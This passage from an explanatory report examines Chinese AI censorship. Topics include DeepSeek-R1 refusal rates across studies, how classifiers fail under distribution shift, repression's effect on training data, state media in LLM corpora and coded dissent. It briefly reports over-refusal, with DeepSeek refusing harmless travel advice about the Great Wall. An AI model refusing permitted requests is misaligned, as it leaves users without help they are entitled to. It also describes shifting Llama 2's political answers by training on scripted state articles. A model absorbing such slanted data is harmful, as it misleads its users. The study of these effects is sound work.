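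R1 had censored all 10,030 of the study's prompts, so they can't provide a refusal rate for R1, but they do allow a comparison with other models. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that DeepSeek used in building R1, censored only 13% of the same prompts when the researchers ran it through Microsoft's cloud service. Ablove and colleagues tested V3 in DeepSeek's own chatbot, where an external filter blocked 37% of the questions at least once. The two tests used different questions, so the difference between the figures doesn't measure the filter's contribution. But V3 seems to have relied on external filtering more than R1 did.

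The trained-in censorship also varied by language. When the researchers translated the 10,030 prompts, R1 censored nearly 100% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. DeepSeek may have done less of this training in Korean and Farsi.

### What counts as a refusal?

The results for R1 depend heavily on how researchers define censorship. In *R1dacted*'s main dataset, 2.7% of the censored replies were explicit refusals, and the rest were stock answers that praised China or repeated the official position. For example, when asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 replied that Taiwan had always been part of China. Pan and Xu identified refusals by looking for words such as "sorry" in short replies, so their method would not count an answer like this as a refusal, although they might have counted it as completely inaccurate.

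*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* used a different test and found much less censorship. The researchers asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics that had appeared in censored articles. In 72 cases, or about 11%, R1 mentioned the topic in its visible reasoning but used none of the topic's key words in its answer. Another 12 requests produced errors or empty replies. This test catches abrupt changes of subject but would miss a paragraph of propaganda about Taiwan, because the paragraph would contain the word "Taiwan".

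The researchers suggest that their figure is also lower because *R1dacted* tested smaller models distilled from R1, which may have stricter moderation. This can't be right, since *R1dacted* found almost no censorship in those models, and its high rates were for R1 itself. The differences in definitions and choice of topics are better explanations. The 646 topics included many on culture, the economy and public health. A request to "comment on this social issue" may also be less likely to trigger a stock answer than a direct question.

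Raw refusal rates can also overstate political censorship, because they include ordinary safety refusals. *R1dacted* examined 1,156 existing prompts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI's o3-mini-high censored about 83% of them, because many also asked for something harmful. Yadav and colleagues used what seems to be a version of the same collection, with 1,360 prompts. A DeepSeek model refused 47% of them and GPT-4o-mini refused 41%. Without the American model for comparison, a reader could easily mistake the whole 47% for Chinese censorship.

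Researchers also need harmless questions to find out how often a chatbot refuses something it should answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* included 20 topics unrelated to China, and R1 censored none of them. With so few topics, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%, so the test can't show whether R1 meets the 2025 standard, which allows a chatbot to refuse no more than 5% of acceptable questions. Harmless questions about China are also more likely to be refused by mistake. For example, Pan and Xu report that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rocks carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

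### Tests from autumn 2026

The German AI company Aleph Alpha published a benchmark of 967 sensitive topics on 28 September 2026. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) ("Chinese AI sometimes answers with propaganda, at other times it prefers to refuse"), models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI gave balanced answers only 17% to 41% of the time. Otherwise they repeated official doctrine, changed the subject or refused.

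These figures are not comparable with Pan and Xu's refusal rates, because an answer that repeats the official position counts as a reply in Pan and Xu's test but as a failure in Aleph Alpha's. A low share of balanced answers therefore doesn't mean the models have become more likely to refuse since 2025. It also doesn't measure a censorship classifier's accuracy, since a model can learn the official position from its training data without any classifier checking its answers.

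CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) also reports restrictions in Alibaba's Qwen, including on Tiananmen Square. Other models are more open. Ozerov's *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (2026) describes tests in which the evaluation company Vals AI asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and said that the United Nations, journalists and researchers had documented the violations extensively.

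## What happens when the content is new?

A classifier should handle a new event that fits its existing categories. It is likely to fail when people describe the event in words that weren't in its training data, or when officials have just changed the rules. Repression makes the problem worse, because frightened people write fewer of the posts needed to train a classifier. Language models trained on text from around the world ease this shortage, but their training data can't include code words invented after it was collected.

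### What the labels predict

Under the leaked Chinese prompt, a model assigns each text a topic. A model trained on such labels should put "The army rescued my village from the flood" and "The army was useless in the flood" in the same category. It sorts texts for someone's attention without judging them. A model trained on past deletions instead learns to copy the censors' decisions, including those that no longer apply.

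Suppose patients' families protest about the invented county hospital by hanging bed sheets on the railings of the new government offices, and people online start calling the protest "laundry day". The table shows how the two kinds of classifier would probably treat five posts. These are deductions from the training labels, not test results. They assume that last year's censors tolerated complaints about hospitals but removed posts about protests, the pattern King and colleagues found in 2011.

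| Post | Topic classifier | Classifier trained on last year's deletions |
|---|---|---|
| "Families are protesting outside the government offices" | Social developments, top priority | Flag |
| "The families outside the offices should thank the county for its new beds" | Social developments, top priority | Uncertain |
| "Third night with no bed at the county hospital" | Social developments, top priority | Allow |
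| "Laundry day again tomorrow, bring your own sheets" | A harmless category | Allow |
| A restaurant review from a town that had protests last year | A harmless category | Possibly flag, because of the town's name |

If the censors still follow the 2011 pattern, they will now want to remove the first four posts, including the one that supports the county. The topic classifier puts three of these at the top of a reviewer's queue but doesn't identify which ones to delete. The deletion classifier reliably catches only one of the four. Both miss the fourth post, the only one that invites people to a protest.

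*AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025) partly supports this distinction between sorting and judging. The study examined an automated censorship system that a leading Chinese internet company sells, and found a notable gap between the system's decisions and those of human censors. It concluded that the system's main strength was profiling users and categorising information on a large scale. The gap doesn't prove that the system was out of date, because human censors also make mistakes and may follow different instructions.

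### New words, new rules and new proportions

Distribution shift, a difference between the texts a classifier was trained on and those it meets in use, can take several forms. The chance of meeting a particular text that is also forbidden is:

p(text and forbidden) = p(text) × p(forbidden | text)

The last term is the probability that a text is forbidden, given what it contains. "Laundry day" changes p(text), because a phrase once used about washing now appears in posts about a protest, and it changes the last term, because the same words now mean something else. A change in the rules can alter the last term even if people keep writing the same things. If a minister falls from favour overnight, a post praising the minister can be acceptable on Monday and forbidden on Tuesday. Even a model that interpreted the post perfectly would misclassify it on Tuesday unless someone gave it the new rule.

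A crisis also raises the base rate, the share of all posts that are forbidden. Suppose one hospital post in 1,000 is forbidden in a quiet week, but one in five is forbidden during the protest. The base-rate odds rise from 1:999 to 1:4, a factor of about 250. A post with a 1% chance of being forbidden in the quiet week had odds of 1:99, so its odds during the protest are about 2.5:1, a probability of 72%. A platform that kept its old scores and flagged posts above 50% would leave this one up. The calculation assumes that forbidden and harmless posts are worded as before, which is rarely true in a crisis.

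### How fear affects the training data

Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression damages the data that a censor needs for training. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem". An earlier version of the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), used the term "Digital Dictator's Dilemma".

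According to this argument, people who fear punishment change what they write. Some stop writing about politics, some praise policies they dislike, and others switch to hints and code words. The classifier's training data therefore contains few open complaints and many insincere compliments. During a crisis, when the government most needs the classifier, it performs worst because people become angry enough to write openly, and such posts are the rarest in its training data.

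Self-censorship harms a classifier's training data more than deletion does, because nobody can collect a complaint that its author decided not to write. A platform can keep a copy of every post it deletes, and China's 2020 provisions require it to keep records of the illegal content it finds. Outside researchers therefore lack the deleted posts, but the company that trains the classifier may still have them.

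This also affects whether a larger dataset would help. Suppose one post in 100,000 openly criticises a national leader. Ten million posts would contain only 100 examples, but a billion would contain 10,000, which should be enough to train a classifier. More data would therefore fix a simple shortage of examples, but it would do much less about a bias in who dares to write and how they phrase it, because the additional posts would be just as cautious.

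In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) extend the argument to the exchange of data between countries. They argue that data from democracies is valuable to repressive AI systems, and that censorship and propaganda can affect AI that companies build in democracies.

### Yang's experiment

Yang tested the argument on Chinese censorship in an experiment that the political scientist Henry Farrell describes in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023). Yang first scored 10 million Weibo posts with a political sensitivity model from a Chinese social media company, which Farrell doesn't name. This approximated real censorship more closely than using a model built by researchers.

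The experiment had four main results:

- The classifier's accuracy fell as repression increased.
- The fall was larger during political crises.
- Adding more data from Chinese social media produced only negligible improvements, according to Farrell.
- Adding posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter about similar subjects improved accuracy significantly.

The results for additional data are the most informative because they help show whether the classifier had too few examples or biased ones. If it had only lacked examples, more Weibo posts should have helped considerably, but they hardly did. Posts by people with less reason to censor themselves made a clear difference.

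The classifier will do worse in a crisis as long as people write differently from how they wrote before, whether or not they mean what they write. Marginal Revolution's version of the abstract describes crises as times "when people reveal their true preferences", but this is debatable, since angry people may exaggerate and others may join in because their friends have.

The company's model may also have made the problem look smaller than it is, because a commercial model is also trained on data collected under repression. If Yang used its scores as the correct answers, any coded criticism it missed would have counted as harmless, and a classifier that missed the same criticism would have looked correct. The abstract gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than that censorship classifiers are close to useless.

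### Do posts from abroad solve the problem?

Yang concludes in the abstract that "the existence of the free world can help boost AI's ability to censor". Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, is more sceptical. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Law (2026) writes that foreign data might improve the algorithms, but that in academic simulations its effect "does not offset the constraint of the politically biased data".

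The two statements are compatible if "offset" means "fully make up for". For example, a classifier might be 90% accurate when people write freely and 70% accurate under heavy repression, and adding foreign posts might raise the second figure to 78%. The posts would then have helped, as Yang found, without fully making up for the lost accuracy, as Law says. A reader who concluded from Law's sentence that foreign data made little difference would have misunderstood Yang's result.

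Foreign posts might help only partly because, as Law points out, people on Weibo use code words that rarely appear on Western platforms, where users don't need them. Law adds that foreign workers hired to write sensitive examples may also not know the slang or the cultural references.

Law therefore advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that the government can't collect coded language from their posts. This would keep some code words out of the training data, which could protect people who use them in China. But Yang's experiment suggests that plain posts could also make it easier to censor people there who speak openly in a crisis. Chinese platforms lack open criticism, and posts from Twitter made the classifier better at recognising it.

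### Models that have read the uncensored web

Most language models are now first trained on a large amount of text from many countries, so a classifier built from one already draws on far more foreign data than Yang took from Twitter. Yang's evidence suggests that this makes the shortage of open criticism less serious. The model can recognise a call for the president to resign without having seen one on Weibo, because its training text includes similar demands in many languages.

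Chinese developers don't necessarily lose this advantage by censoring their models. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes mentioned a sensitive subject in its reasoning but left it out of its answer, so it could recognise subjects it wouldn't discuss. A platform could also classify posts with a less censored model, because China's interim measures on generative AI exempt internal use.

In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) argues that changes to algorithms, computing power or the amount of data are "insufficient to solve the authoritarian data problem". This is probably right if solving the problem means eliminating it. But Yang also says that data from countries without internet censorship could make censorship more efficient, and general-purpose models are trained on a lot of such data.

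A model with broad knowledge of the world can still lack knowledge of the censor's rules. GPT-4o had presumably been trained on plenty of text about French politics and law, but in tests by Yadav and colleagues it was far worse than models trained on past decisions at predicting which tweets were withheld in France. A Chinese platform that relied on a general model would still have to give it the rules officials had issued that week.

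Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue more broadly in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that better AI and more processing power can't remove the choice between punishing innocent people and missing real opponents, because real threats are so rare. A system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people for ten real threats would wrongly flag about 10,000 innocent people.

This goes too far, because a better system with a false positive rate of 0.01% would wrongly flag only about 100 people, and the police could realistically investigate all of them. They would still have to choose between two kinds of error, but the consequences would be much smaller. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue more convincingly that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. A classifier with a very low error rate on last month's posts can make more errors on new ones because people have started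 to write differently. Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI can help authoritarian rulers filter content "with predictable cues", which covers a lot of ordinary censorship.

### State media in the training data

The web is not a neutral source of Chinese text. More than nine in ten Chinese speakers live in mainland China, according to Yang's 2024 article. Baidu Baike has over 27 million entries, compared with 1.3 million in Chinese Wikipedia.

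Waight, Yang and colleagues measured the effect of official media in *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). They collected 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for long passages with the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text used to train language models.

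About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64% of the total and around 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share rose to between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword. Known government or news sites supplied 12% of the matching documents, so blocking those sites would remove only a small part of the official text.

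To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. The original model answered yes when asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country.

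Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data, so the comparison can't prove that state media caused the difference. Chinese web text may be more favourable to China for other reasons, which is why the experiment with Llama 2 is important.

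Waight and colleagues studied answers to questions, not classification, so the consequences for censorship classifiers are uncertain. A model trained on a lot of official language might treat it as normal and classify independent reporting as suspicious. It might also be better at detecting mockery of official phrases, since it would recognise the originals. Developers can't assume that training a model on "the whole web" exposes it to a balanced account of Chinese politics in Chinese.

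### Coded language

Xiao Qiang, who examined the leaked dataset, expects language models to make censorship more efficient and more granular. Law argues that people can still invent expressions faster than the system can learn them, and writes that "AI cannot censor ideas it has never read". The first claim is more convincing than the second. A language model can classify a new sentence if the words have their usual meanings, so new ideas in plain language can still be censored, but new meanings for old words are much harder to detect.

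Xiao and Law are therefore describing different kinds of post. A model should be good at finding an undisguised complaint about a county hospital, even one with no forbidden words. It is unlikely to catch "Laundry day again tomorrow" unless something else in the post, or in other posts, connects the phrase with the protest.

People who use a code word face a similar problem, because their readers have to understand it too. If a post has enough clues for a stranger to work out the meaning, a capable model may also do so, but without clues only people who already know the code will understand it. A phrase that spreads widely enough to bring thousands of people to a protest will also reach censors, journalists and websites that explain it. Readers once needed inside knowledge to understand the euphemism "May 35th", but by 2025 four Chinese chatbots were blocking questions about it.

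This happened to an ordinary phrase in September 2025. During a military parade in Beijing, a live microphone picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and the possibility of living to 150. According to Law, discussion of "150 years old" rose sharply on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about Xi and "immortality". The message stayed on the sender's computer but vanished from their phone, and the colleague never received it. Another user tested the phrase and got the same result.

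The two users' experiences fit a keyword list that somebody updated after the parade, though they can't show how WeChat's filter works. "Immortality" is a common word in Chinese legends, and a classifier that took context into account should not have blocked it until Xi mentioned the subject. If WeChat used a keyword, it probably also blocked harmless messages about folk tales. The platform could react quickly because everybody knew what the joke was about.

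The blank sheets of paper that people held up during protests in November 2022 were harder to censor because there was no text to classify. Law cites them as evidence that the government can be slow to respond to a new form of dissent. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the authorities later detained or pressured some participants and suppressed discussion of the protests. They also describe an abrupt relaxation of pandemic restrictions in December 2022. The delay before content is deleted can matter more than the deletion itself, because a slogan may only need to circulate for a few days to have an effect.

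Other specialists disagree about how much protection coded speech still offers. An interview in Global Issues' *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) describes a system that isn't omniscient but has very few blind spots. In Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships*, Roberts calls online censorship a "cat and mouse game" and expects it to continue with AI. Jennifer Pan agrees, but says it's unknown whether AI will make processing information more efficient overall, since the same models also generate much more text that somebody has to sort. A writer could use a chatbot to generate many new euphemisms, but the intended readers would also have to learn what they mean.

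### Languages with little data

A classifier needs examples in each language, and some languages have very few. Suppose one post in 1,000 is forbidden and a developer wants 1,000 forbidden examples. A platform with 10 million Mandarin posts a day would produce them in under two and a half hours. With 10,000 Kazakh posts a day, it would need 100 days, and many of the examples would be out of date by then.

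Fear probably makes this shortage worse, because ethnic minorities whom the state watches closely have more reason to avoid writing about politics. The Ethnic Unity Law could also reduce the supply of minority-language text in the long run. It makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching, so some people who would have written in Tibetan or Mongolian may write in Mandarin instead, which is much easier for classifiers to process.

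In their November 2026 article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Lopez and Ottinger argue that AI cannot yet fully meet the law's demands. They found that models would still write hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian, which is evidence of a gap in refusal training but does not directly test a censorship classifier. A model might correctly label hate speech in Kazakh when asked, yet still write it because its developer trained it to refuse mainly in Mandarin and English.

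The state is trying to fill the gap. The Turkistan Times reports that the Minzu University laboratory that gathers online material from minority regions is also developing language models for Korean, Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian. The laboratory claims to have built large databases in more than ten minority languages. Lopez and Ottinger also see progress in the state's data collection, but find that it isn't reaching the commercial models people use.

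Global Issues describes systems that already scan text, audio and video in Tibetan and Uyghur for dissent, religious activity and cultural advocacy. This is consistent with the evidence of weak performance, since a system can scan a language and still misunderstand much of it. International Campaign for Tibet's *DeepZang* cites user comments about translation errors by DeepZang, a Tibetan-language AI model, but a few complaints are weak evidence of how accurate the model is.

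Weak classifiers don't always benefit the people who speak these languages. A platform that can't tell a prayer from a protest in Tibetan might leave both online, or it might delete both to be safe, especially if it faces penalties only for what it misses.

### The usual remedies and their delays

People can fix a classifier only after they notice that something has changed. Ryan and colleagues describe dashboards that alert compliance teams to sudden increases in sensitive keywords, shifts in sentiment and possible "public opinion incidents". These should detect a familiar name that suddenly appears in thousands of posts. A dashboard that counts only known keywords would miss "laundry day", but one that counted every phrase could detect an unusual rise in the number of people writing about laundry.

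Companies also rely on people to notice new content. Job advertisements from 2025 ask content reviewers for a "strong sense of news sensitivity", "political acumen" and an eye for subjects that are becoming popular online. Ryan and colleagues cite Open Technology Fund research that found more than 3,000 human resource companies recruiting and supplying censorship staff in 2025. The classifier has only the text, but a reviewer who follows local news can understand the reference to the bed sheets immediately.

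Once the company knows about the problem, it has several ways to respond:

| Remedy | Main delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Add a keyword | Until somebody learns the new word | Blocks harmless uses and misses new spellings |
| Edit the written policy | Until somebody writes and tests the rule | The model may not apply the rule correctly |
| Lower the threshold | Almost none | Flags many more harmless posts |
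| Send posts to reviewers | Grows with the number of posts | Reviewers get tired and disagree |
| Retrain the classifier | Until there are enough labelled examples | The rules may change again in the meantime |

Companies can add a keyword quickly, but China's 2025 standard requires chatbot providers to update their keyword lists only once a week. If a provider updated no more often than that, and new words were equally likely to appear at any time, a word would circulate for an average of three and a half days before the next update. For the questions that a chatbot must refuse, which have a monthly minimum, the average wait would be about two weeks. Companies can act sooner, and WeChat seems to have done so after the parade.

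Editing a written policy can be almost as fast if the classifier is designed to read one, but the model may misapply the new rule, as Ant Group's SingGuard often did. A clear rule such as "flag posts that use 'laundry day' to refer to the hospital protest" might be easier to apply than an abstract one. However, someone has to learn what the phrase means before writing the rule, and the protesters can switch to another phrase.

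Lowering the threshold is the only remedy that needs no knowledge of the new content. It catches posts that the old classifier found slightly suspicious, along with many harmless ones. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a cycle they call "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten controls around sensitive moments, provoke complaints and then abruptly loosen the controls. Their main example is China's pandemic restrictions, where an official health code could confine people to their homes, so it shows the general danger of a rigid cutoff more than how platforms adjust their classifiers. A lower threshold also still misses a post that scores close to zero, as "laundry day" probably would.

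Human review becomes slow when too many posts arrive at once. If a protest produces a million posts and each reviewer can check 300 an hour, 500 reviewers would need nearly seven hours, which leaves plenty of time for someone to announce a meeting place. The platform could hide every post until a reviewer had checked it, but that would also hide harmless posts for up to seven hours.

Retraining helps the classifier recognize the new language more lastingly, but it needs examples. If 200 posts a day use the new phrase, collecting 1,000 real examples would take five days even if reviewers found every one. Once somebody had explained the phrase, another language model could generate examples much faster, as Alibaba's team did for Qwen3Guard. Official procedures may add delay. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, major Chinese platforms have had to register details of their recommendation algorithms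 since March 2022 and update the filing when the systems change. Major updates can lead to a security review.

Retraining can also repeat the original mistake. In a system like Baidu's, which learns from reviewers' decisions on borderline cases, a post that the classifier confidently labels harmless never reaches a reviewer, so retraining can't correct the error. Reviewers can catch such errors by also checking a random sample of the posts that the classifier allowed, but a rare phrase can take days to turn up. If 200 of a platform's million daily posts say "laundry day" and reviewers check a random 1,000 each day, they will see one about every five days.
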